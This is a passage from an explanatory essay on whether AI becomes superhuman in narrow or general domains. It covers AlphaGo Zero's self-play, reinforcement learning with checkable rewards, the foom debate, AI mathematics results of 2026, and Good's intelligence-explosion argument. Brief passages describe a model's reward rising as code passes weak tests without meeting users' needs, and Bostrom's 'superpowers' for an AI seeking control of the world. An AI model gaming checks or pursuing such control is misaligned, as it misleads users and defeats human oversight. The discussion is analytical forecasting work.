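| AlphaGo Zero, Go, larger network | AlphaGo Lee (time not given) | 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master, a later version, 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish after 4 hours | 9 hours | Won 155, drew 839 and lost 6 against Stockfish |
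| AlphaZero, shogi | The program Elmo after 2 hours | 12 hours | Won 91.2% against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours | 13 days | Won 61% against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million, so AlphaZero's advantage came from choosing better positions to examine. It also beat Stockfish when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. In the previous section's terms, this advantage looks more like quality than speed.

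The programs fit a great deal of practice into these short times by playing many games at once. If a game of Go lasts about 200 moves at 0.4 seconds each, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games contain about 12 years of play, and roughly 1,500 of them must have been running at any moment. For chess, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported 44 million games in nine hours, or more than 1,300 per second. The programs learned less from each game than a person would, but they played far more games.

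How quickly a system becomes superhuman also depends on where one starts counting. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training, but chess programs had already been superhuman for about two decades. Go is a better example of a fast rise to superhuman play. The final training run took days, the project that led to it took a few years, and Go programs had used tree search since 2006. A forecaster watching only the strength of Go programs would have seen a long plateau followed by a jump.

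### What makes a burst possible

The rules of Go determine who has won, so AlphaGo Zero could grade millions of games without a human judge. This makes Go a checkable task, meaning that a program can grade answers reliably and with little computation. The rules also give the exact position that follows each move, which the search needs to look ahead. Silver and colleagues list perfect knowledge of the rules among the few things they built in, along with the grid shape of the board and, for Go, its symmetries.

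Practice was also fast because no part of it depended on physical processes. Suppose a laboratory wanted 4.9 million experimental results and could run 1,500 experiments at once, about the number of games AlphaGo Zero had in progress. If each experiment lasted a week, the results would take 63 years. A faster computer would not shorten the experiments. An accurate simulation would remove the delay, but someone would first have to know the science well enough to write it.

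Self-play also gives a program an opponent of equal strength at every stage, so its games stay informative from the first random moves onward. A beginner who plays only against a world champion, by contrast, loses every game and learns little from the results. Mathematics has no opponent to set the level of difficulty, so someone has to supply suitable problems.

### The same recipe in language models

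Mathematics and programming meet most of these conditions. A program can compare a numerical answer with the correct one, run code against tests, or check every step of a formal proof. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these along with games as domains for "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards", and gives the loss as

L(θ) = −E[verify(y, y*)] + β · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an answer that the model samples, y* is the reference answer, and verify returns the checker's score. E is the average over questions and sampled answers. π_θ is the language model in training and π_ref is an earlier copy of it. D_KL measures how much the two models differ, and β sets the penalty for that difference. Minimising the loss makes correct answers more likely while keeping the model fairly close to its starting point.

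Before the switch to checkable rewards, developers mostly used reinforcement learning to fit language models to human preferences, which requires people to compare answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this switch as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024–2026.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a simple example. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), it started as a language model trained on a large body of text, then improved through reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples of reasoning. It received one reward for a correct answer and another for setting out its reasoning in the required format. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), which reproduced the approach, found that the format reward was unnecessary and that it was enough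 to give a score of 1 for an answer that matched the correct one and 0 for anything else.

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to the same question and compares them with one another. Suppose the model gives 16 answers and four are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the four right answers more likely and the reasoning in the other 12 less likely. Like tree search, which the algorithm does not use, sampling many attempts and favouring the successful ones gives the model something better than its average answer to learn from.

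During training, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to stop and re-examine its approach, which nobody had programmed it to do. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes this change and also reports that the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek fixed these defects with extra training on written examples and called the result DeepSeek-R1.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a score of 79.8%, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. R1's competitive programming rating was 2,029, compared with V3's 1,134. Some of that gain may come from the written examples. R1 improved less at practical software engineering. DeepSeek attributed this to a shortage of suitable training tasks, which fits the idea that a model's skill grows in areas where it can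 practise on tasks with checkable answers. R1 beat the average human competitor on AIME, which is well short of superhuman, but language models have since proved famous open conjectures, in 2026.

AlphaProof is even closer to AlphaZero. DeepMind (2024) built it by combining a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm, and had it write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. According to a 2025 Nature Asia press release, DeepMind automatically translated 80 million mathematical statements into formal language for it to practise on. These problems took the place of the opponent that a game would provide. Together with a second system for geometry, AlphaProof earned 28 of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal.

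Both of these systems relied on a language model that had already learned from human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from nothing. DeepSeek-R1 could still hold a conversation after its training in mathematics. The recipe can therefore produce either a specialist that can do only one thing or a broad system that is stronger in some domains than in others.

### Why a burst ends

A player who makes the best move in every position cannot improve further, and many experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) therefore proposed comparing AlphaZero with known cases of perfect play. But superhuman Go programs still have blind spots, so they stopped improving for some reason other than reaching perfect play.

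Under the loss formula, the network would have nothing more to learn from the search about which move to choose if the search returned exactly the probabilities the network had proposed. AlphaGo Zero did not reach that point. After 40 days of training, its network playing without search had a rating of 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the complete program. The search was still finding much better moves than the network alone, probably because a network of that size could not learn them all. If so, more progress would have required a larger network or a better design, as well as more games.

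Language models can run out of useful problems. In the example of 16 answers, if all of them are right or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The questions must therefore become harder as the model improves, but not so hard that it never succeeds. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that training often stalls or collapses on long tasks, where rewards are rare and individual steps are hard to check.

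The checker's reward can also stop being a good guide to a model's ability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* argues that checkable rewards fail only when a wrong answer passes the check, as when code passes weak tests without doing what its users need. That is a large exception, since few programs have tests that cover everything. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The average reward on problems held back from training rose from 0.022 to 0.581 by step 430, then stopped improving while results on the training problems continued to improve. The study concluded that a rising reward alone does not show that a model has become better at verification.

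### Why this is not recursive self-improvement

AlphaGo Zero has a feedback loop in which each network helps to produce the training data for the next, and DeepMind called the program its own teacher. This loop loosely fits the definition of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and the improved AI then does the next round of improvement.

The program improved only at Go, though. Its selection rule, loss and network structure stayed the same throughout training, and its skill at Go gave it no way to change them. Better games gave it better training data, but it learned from them by the same fixed procedure. A recursively self-improving system would also improve that procedure, perhaps by designing a network that learns more from each game.

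Human researchers did the design work. After AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind's researchers switched the network to a newer type of layer and merged two networks into one. Silver and colleagues tested these changes and found that each was worth about 600 Elo points. The researchers also used a separate optimisation program to choose the search settings before the main run. They then designed the next advance, AlphaZero, and had to train a separate copy for each game.

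Programming differs from Go in that training procedures are themselves programs, so a language model that becomes very good at code could help rewrite the procedure that trained it. The training loop that produced DeepSeek-R1 did not include such rewriting.

### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

AlphaGo Zero revived an argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In 2008 they had debated "foom", the idea that a single AI system could suddenly become far more capable than everything else in the world. Hanson thought capable AI would depend on accumulated knowledge and many specialised components from different companies, so no single project would pull far ahead. Yudkowsky put more weight on the basic design.

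Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. The program discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. One laboratory had built it from a few simple parts. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to far surpassing them all, which he took to mean that "you don't even need self-improvement" for a sudden jump in ability.

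Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. But he replied that people had access to the same closed system and took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. Anyone who expects slow progress elsewhere would have to assume that the wider world contains vital facts that even a very fast learner could not pick up quickly. The comparison with people somewhat overstates the program's speed, since many machines running at once did about 12 years of thinking in those three days. Yudkowsky's post also mentions only the four TPUs that AlphaGo Zero used to play matches, but its training took far more hardware.

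Hanson replied that a game was a poor guide to their debate over whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He pointed out that simple general tools had long given computers superhuman ability at particular tasks, such as sorting lists and fitting lines to data. AlphaGo Zero was another such tool. Most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, and he expected the many details of those combinations to matter more than the architecture. He thought that learning how complex broadly capable systems are, such as the human brain, would provide better evidence.

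The two hardly disagree about narrow superintelligence. Both accept that a simple method can suddenly produce superhuman skill in a suitable domain, as AlphaGo Zero shows. Hanson is right that AlphaGo Zero does not show the same for domains that lack a perfect simulator and a clear winner, such as laboratory science and business strategy.

Later evidence on architecture favours Yudkowsky. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, observed that much of it also applies to GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that beat many specialised programs using a simple, standard design and a great deal of computing power. These are the kind of broad systems Hanson had asked about, but they learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, so they also support his view that accumulated knowledge matters. Nobody has yet built a system that broad without any human data, as was done with AlphaGo Zero.

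## Whether specialised or general systems become superhuman first

Most of the programs that first beat the best people at something were specialised, including chess engines and AlphaZero. In 2026, however, general-purpose language models began solving famous open problems in mathematics faster than mathematicians ever had. There are theoretical reasons to expect either kind of system to become superhuman first, and there are now enough results to test those reasons.

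### The no-free-lunch theorem

People who expect specialists to win often cite a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns search methods, which try one candidate solution after another in the hope of a high score. Averaged over every possible problem, all search methods perform equally well. In symbols,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here f is a problem, a rule that gives each candidate a score, and the sum runs over all such rules. The two methods are a₁ and a₂, m is the number of different candidates each has tried, and d is the list of scores it has found. If every problem is equally likely, both methods are equally likely to produce any given list of scores.

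An example with three boxes shows why. Each box holds a 0 or a 1, so there are eight possible arrangements. If a method opens the first box and finds a 1, four arrangements remain, and the second and third boxes each hold a 1 in two of them. Opening the first box therefore reveals nothing about the other two, so a clever method finds 1s no faster than a random one.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, published in February 2026, Judah Goldfeder, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun and two colleagues use the theorem to argue against definitions of general intelligence that cover anything computable. The argument succeeds against those definitions, but it does not show that specialists beat generalists at tasks people care about, because the average gives equal weight to every arrangement and almost all arrangements have no pattern. With a million boxes,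 fewer than one arrangement in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than a full list of the contents.

Real problems have patterns, and a learner that exploits them does worse only on patternless problems, which hardly anyone needs to solve. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore allows a single system to be the best at chess, protein folding and tax law. The theorem also doesn't hold under the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which gives simpler tasks more weight.

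### The argument from equal resources

Goldfeder and colleagues make the more practical argument that, when energy is limited, a system that concentrates it on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads the same amount over many. Tasks can also interfere with each other. When a network trains on two tasks at once, learning one may change its weights in ways that make it worse at the other, which researchers call negative transfer. Biologists see something similar in generalist organisms, which have traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them.

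Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of an AI that has to fold both proteins and laundry. They say it would not match a protein specialist at folding proteins "unless it internally recovers specialization". Some large models already do this by sending each query to a subset of their parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues count that in favour of specialisation, but it also weakens their conclusion, because a single system with specialised parts can still reuse across tasks whatever those tasks have in common.

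How much the budget argument matters depends on that overlap and on who has the budget. Suppose there are ten tasks, and effort spent on shared groundwork helps all ten equally. The table gives the training effort that benefits each task, first when the tasks share nothing and then when 80% of a generalist's budget can go to shared groundwork.

| System and total budget | No overlap | 80% shared groundwork |
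|---|---|---|
| Specialist in one task, 100 units | 100 | 100 |
| Generalist in ten tasks, 100 units | 10 | 82 |
| Generalist in ten tasks, 1,000 units | 100 | 820 |

With equal budgets, the specialist does better in both columns, though not by much in the second. But ten specialists need 1,000 units, and putting all of that into one generalist would give each task about eight times as much useful training. Negative transfer would lower the generalist's figures, and diminishing returns would keep the benefit of the extra training below eightfold. Comparing the two designs at equal budgets is fair, but it is a poor guide to what companies will build, partly because a generalist can earn money from all ten uses, which may fund a larger budget.

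Goldfeder and colleagues also accept the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. But they distinguish expert knowledge from focus. Developers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system would still gain from working only on proteins. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether anyone will pay for a specialised system when a general model is nearly as good.

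### Armstrong's doubt about general intelligence

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, questioned the assumption that one of the best ways to reach a goal in a particular domain is to build a general intelligence and let it specialise (*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, 2014). Researchers had been thinking about general intelligence since the field began in the 1950s, yet their successes were in chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and driving. Armstrong thought this record should lower confidence that general intelligence was feasible, though he remained convinced that it was possible.

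To show what a world without effective generalists might look like, Armstrong imagined three kinds of intelligence (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100. A system's power is the product of its three scores, so one very low score greatly reduces it. Suppose three systems take equal effort to build and have scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5). Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised system is the most powerful, even though the formula favours balance. Armstrong added that specialists might combine badly. If (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) merge into (21, 21, 5), the result has a power of 2,205, which is less than either had alone.

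Armstrong made up these numbers, so they show only that a specialist could be the better investment. The result is also fragile. A balanced system needs a score of only about 13.6 on each scale to reach a power of 2,500, so if developers learned to build (14, 14, 14) for the same effort, the generalist would be the better investment.

Wei Dai objected in the comments that evolution seems to have favoured generality. People can specialise in chemical engineering or programming, and no species evolved to do those jobs before humans did. Armstrong replied that humans are poor general intelligences by any objective measure, and that "a minimum of understanding and planning go a long way", especially when each generation builds on the last. He amended his view to say that the most effective and dangerous AI might have a bare minimum of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one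 narrow kind.

### LeCun's proposal and Hassabis's reply

Goldfeder and colleagues go further than Armstrong and want the field to drop AGI as its goal. They argue that people are not general, because evolution fitted them to a small range of tasks and they can't see their own blind spots. They say Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because he loses to programs that are not particularly difficult to write.

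Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, since nobody could test every skill separately. This avoids an ever-growing list of benchmarks, but someone still has to choose which tasks to use when measuring learning speed, and the paper does not specify how to decide which tasks are useful.

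The proposal supports narrow systems less than its title suggests. A machine that could learn to beat people at *anything* they do would be general in the ordinary sense, with far more potential than a median-human AGI. It would specialise afterwards, when it adapts to a task. LeCun is therefore mainly arguing about how to build and measure capable AI, not predicting that separate narrow machines will arrive first.

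In December 2025, before the paper came out, DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains "are in fact extremely general". On this view, a brain resembles a Turing machine because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed. The paper responds that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems even if they are approximately Turing-complete.

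Both sides can be right about brains, since a person can learn any of thousands of trades and still fail at nearly every arbitrary computable function. Hassabis's comparison is more useful for forecasting, because AI developers also care about the trades. But his reply does not settle which kind of machine will first surpass people in a given trade, since chess programs beat human brains even though brains are more general.

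The paper also doubts that language models of the usual kind will lead to SAI. These models produce text one token at a time, and LeCun has argued that their errors accumulate. If each token has an independent chance e of being a fatal mistake, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e at 0.1%, this gives 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The formula assumes that a model never notices and fixes a mistake. But reasoning models recheck their work, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to do, and a proof checker such as Lean rejects any invalid step. The long proofs that language models produced in 2026 are strong evidence that the formula does not describe these models.

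### What breadth contributes

A general system can use an idea from one field in another. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He and others had used it in papers on curvature. In October 2026 the trick and those papers appeared in an OpenAI model's solutions to two problems that, in Sauer's words, "could not be farther apart".

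Some problems seem to require this kind of breadth. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. SBS News' *160년 난제 리만 가설마저 풀어낸 AI…인간 수학자는 번역가로 전락할까* (2026) sorted the proof's 175,187 computer files by subject. Arithmetic and algebraic geometry made up 23% of the total size, representation theory 18%, and algebra and combinatorics 17%. Analytic number theory, the field most closely associated with the problem, made up only 0.5%.

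Those percentages need some caution because the size of a file is a poor measure of the importance of its ideas. The files contained about 17 million lines, and according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, a version of 300,000 lines soon followed, so more than 98% of the original bulk was unnecessary. Alpöge's own account is better evidence. In the letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he describes starting from a combination of "two quite different ideas" in a simplified setting and guiding the work to the right analogous setting, where Claude then outpaced him.

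But all of these fields belong to mathematics. The examples favour a model that covers many areas of mathematics over one limited to number theory, but a model that covered all of mathematics and nothing else might have found the same proofs. The case for a fully general model has to rest more on cost, since one training run can serve mathematicians, programmers and everyone else, and on language, since people have written down most of mathematics in ordinary prose and a model needs broad skill with language to learn from it.

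### Specialists led, then general models caught up

Specialised systems clearly came first in board games. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess when no program could hold a reasonable conversation. AlphaFold, the main example Goldfeder and colleagues use, is another success for specialised design. Its developers chose the architecture and training data for predicting protein structures, and it set a new standard of accuracy on that problem.

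Both examples suit specialised systems unusually well. Chess is a self-contained game with a few fixed rules, and AlphaFold had a well-defined input and output and many known protein structures to learn from. Neither system needed to read a textbook or understand a request in English.

In competition mathematics, specialised systems led general ones for about a year. AlphaProof and its partner system for geometry narrowly missed gold at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad. According to Live Science, people first had to translate the problems into a special computer language. Solving them then took several days, whereas human contestants have four and a half hours per sitting. In 2025, Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's general model that reasons for longer, solved five of the six problems within the time limit and reached the gold-medal standard.

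There are signs of a similar change in biology. Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* cites a report that OpenAI's ordinary language models have become good at designing functional proteins, a task for which developers had built specialised biology models. This doesn't show that general models outperform the best specialised ones, however.

### Which systems produced the mathematics of 2026

The clearest case is the unit distance problem. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that arrangements based on a square grid were close to the best possible. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by finding an infinite family of better arrangements. OpenAI says the proof came from a new general-purpose reasoning model that was not trained specifically for mathematics, built to search through proof strategies or aimed at this problem.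 Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes it as a language model trained for general reasoning.

The next major result also came from a general model. In July, Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) discussed a counterexample found with help from Fable, which Anthropic had released for general use in June. The conjecture is that a certain kind of polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse, and the counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions.

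For several later results, the evidence about the system is less complete:

| Result | Date in 2026 | System |
|---|---|---|
| 372 open problems fully or partly solved | October | An OpenAI "internal frontier model" |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | Internal Claude models, working with Alpöge |
| VP ≠ VNP, on the limits of efficient computation | November | Claude, then an OpenAI system |
| Invariant subspace problem, on operators in infinite-dimensional spaces | December | An internal Claude research model |

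The phrase "internal frontier model" comes from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* instead uses "specialized math model" for the model behind the company's earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) says the same model produced the October results. OpenAI has more direct knowledge of the model, and "frontier model" usually means a company's most capable general system, but the phrase does not rule out extra training in mathematics.

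The Claude results raise a similar question about whether the system was general or specialised. Claude is a family of general models, and Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* reports that Claude both proved VP ≠ VNP and wrote a 70-page paper about it. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) confirms that the computer-checked proof settles the intended question and credits an internal Claude research model. That model could be an ordinary unreleased general model or one with additional mathematical training.

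General models on public sale can evidently do research mathematics, even if the record-setting internal models had extra preparation. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem on which the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had spent considerable time. Abhishek Saha, a mathematics professor in London, used GPT-5.5 Pro to do in a day routine work that would once have taken him weeks.

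A general-purpose model may owe its mathematical skill partly to training on a great many mathematical problems with checkable answers, not just to its breadth. No one has published a test against a mathematics-only model with an equal budget. Such a model might do even better, as the argument from equal resources predicts. The 2026 results show that general models reached superhuman mathematics first under the budgets companies chose, which is what a forecaster most needs to know.

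### How far ahead of people the models are

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. The recent pace is therefore sixteen times that of the best earlier year.

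djbinder found no support for the idea that AI depends on counterexamples, which might seem easier for a machine because it can try many candidates and needs only one success. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that counterexamples were also about a fifth of the results in OpenAI's October release (78 of 372).

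The October release also gives some idea of how often the model fails. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and obtained results on 372, or about 9%. The model fully solved 63% of those 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved roughly 6% of the problems posed. That is a very high rate for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the model mostly worked from a single prompt and used only about three hours' worth of computing for each solution. More attempts might have solved more of the problems.

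OpenAI has not released data on the problems its model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times points out, so outsiders can't tell whether the failures were the hardest problems or whether they cluster in particular fields. An earlier test suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation. In First Proof, a set of ten research problems, OpenAI's model appeared to solve five and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, though one of the six is disputed. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, each solved several that the other could not. If the same problems were hardest for every system, the stronger system would have solved every problem the weaker one did.

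Predictions about this unevenness have a mixed record. Alberto (2026) recalls in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that in January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt put AI at "about the level of a contest problem". That estimate was out of date by May. Litt gave it in an interview published by Epoch AI, a research group, which wrote in the title that AI's mathematical abilities could stay uneven for a long time. The First Proof results are compatible with this second prediction, which is about how uneven AI's abilities are rather than their overall level.

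### The same models' weak spots

Some of these models often guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. At that rate, if it answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 and decline to answer 16. A careful human expert would probably decline far more often.

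The rate varies greatly between models. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In the example above, Argon's rate would mean only one or two wrong answers. So general systems need not guess at high rates, and developers can probably reduce guessing through training. Guessing matters less in mathematics, where a checker can reject a wrong proof, than in law or medicine, where a confident wrong answer may go unnoticed.

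Defector calls AI's results in physics mixed, and mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Physicists have also failed to produce one after decades of work, so this does not show that the model is worse than they are. More usefully, Defector suggests that AI does best in deductive fields, such as mathematics and theoretical computer science, and that its advantage shrinks as a field depends more on experiment. This matches the conditions for rapid training described in the previous section.

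### Whether one common factor explains the scores

If all of a model's abilities improved together, superhuman performance in mathematics would suggest that superhuman performance in other areas was close behind. People who do well on one mental test do tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise with a common factor called *g*. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Armstrong argued that *g* reflects correlations between specialised parts of the human mind, and that AI systems need not show the same correlations.

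Researchers test for a common factor by fitting a model to a table of scores. In its simplest form,

s_ij = a_j + b_j · g_i + e_ij

Here s_ij is AI model i's score on test j, and g_i is a single number for that model's overall ability. Each test has a baseline a_j and a sensitivity b_j to overall ability, and e_ij is the unexplained remainder. If the remainders are small, one number per model predicts nearly all of the scores.

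Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, applied factor analysis to two public leaderboards, one with 1,232 language models and the other with 88. A single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in performance. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, explained the scores better than one.

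The studies differ in their models and tests, so they may conflict less than they seem to. Both predate the reasoning models that now excel at mathematics. A strong common factor in 2023 could partly reflect the wide range of models on the leaderboards, since a larger model with more training data would do better at nearly everything. Training on checkable tasks improves some abilities more than others, so it could weaken the correlations.

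Even a perfect common factor would allow a very uneven profile, because it describes how models differ from one another and not how each of their skills compares with people's. Suppose three successive models score 20, 50 and 80 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 in everyday reasoning, while a typical person scores 40 on both. Assigning the models overall abilities of 1, 2 and 3 predicts every score exactly, because each model scores 30 points higher than the last in mathematics and 10 points higher in everyday reasoning. Yet the third model scores twice as high as the person in mathematics and still scores lower in everyday reasoning.

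### Intelligence without a linear order

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea of a single scale from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are so many goals and environments, they think any way of listing and weighting them all would be arbitrary. One scoring system might rate an AI at 3.56, while an equally reasonable one might give it a very different score.

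Which of two systems is more intelligent can depend on how much weight each ability is given. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in common sense, while system B scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, A has the higher average, 60 to 55. If common sense counts three times as much as mathematics, B leads by 57.5 to 45.

But a system C that scored 95 and 70 would beat both of the others whatever the weights. General superintelligence is close to this case, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument leaves that concept largely intact. It is a stronger objection to treating "human-level" as a stage on the way, because many different mixtures of strengths and weaknesses could count as roughly human overall, and an AI may never have the human mixture.

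Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to stay uneven, with odd mistakes even within its best domains, and call this "strange intelligence". They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's category of "savant" systems, which exceed people at some skills and fall well short at others. Schneider warns that people who don't worry about superintelligence until an AI has a human-like range of abilities could be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think highly capable but uneven systems are much more likely than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything, since machines with a different architecture from humans will probably keep some weaknesses.

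That last prediction is less certain than the rest. Different architectures have different weaknesses, but a system can still beat people at the tasks it is weakest at. It might be a thousand times better than people at one task and twice as good at another. Their practical advice is sound whether or not the prediction holds. People fall for optical illusions, so a strange failure, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, does not prove that a system lacks broad ability. A brilliant score on one kind of test is not proof of broad ability either.

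### Whether a general model with a few peaks counts

A broadly competent model still counts as a narrow superintelligence if it far surpasses the best people in only a few skills. The 2026 models qualify at least in solving open mathematical problems, which they have recently done faster than the whole profession did in any earlier year. It is less clear that they qualify in mathematics as a whole, because mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and build theories that others can use. In an open letter reported by Hindustan Times, 28 Fields medallists warned that using open problems to test AI could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding.

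A model that is superhuman in one field could also meet the definition of AGI, which makes it harder to say which comes first. In mathematics, unlike chess, superhuman skill arrived in systems that were already broad, so a forecaster who looked only for specialised programs would have missed it.

Stockfish will remain a chess program however much stronger it gets, but a general model's next version may be superhuman in a domain where the current one is mediocre. Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes on the Riemann proof, expects the proof's methods to generalise to making AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI.

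## Why skill at AI research alone might be enough

A program that becomes better at AI research, unlike one that becomes better at chess, might build an even better AI researcher, which might then build programs that can negotiate or do engineering. If so, AI research is the one narrow skill that could produce all the others.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good first made the argument in a lecture at IBM. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he wrote that once a machine was "good enough", people could use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. His better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), starts with a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Those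 machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The earlier version assumes less because it needs only a machine that is good enough at design. The later one starts with a general superintelligence but uses only one of its skills. If the argument depends only on that skill, the first machine could lack the others. *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before 2000. He was wrong about the date, but the argument is about what such a machine would lead to.

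### Seed AI and intelligence amplification

Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls coining the term "seed AI" in 1998 for the system that starts this process (*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, MIRI, 2017). He meant a system slightly better than people at solving problems in general.

Bostrom's narrower seed AI starts with a talent for AI research, which he calls "intelligence amplification" in the sixth chapter of his 2014 book. It is one of six "superpowers" that he thinks could matter to an AI seeking control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. That is a far higher standard than beating the best human researcher.

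At first, programmers do most of the work of improving a seed AI. The AI contributes more and more, until its own efforts become the main cause of its improvement and an intelligence explosion begins. Bostrom writes that if a system can raise its own intelligence, "all other intellectual abilities are within a system's indirect reach", because it can build whatever skills it lacks.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggests that the system might stay narrow for most of this process because it might have to relearn everything each time it redesigned itself. It would save effort by learning only what it needed for the next redesign and leaving other skills until the design was final. Its weakness at those other skills would then be a poor guide to how far the process had gone. However, relearning may take only modest effort, since an old version can help train the new one.

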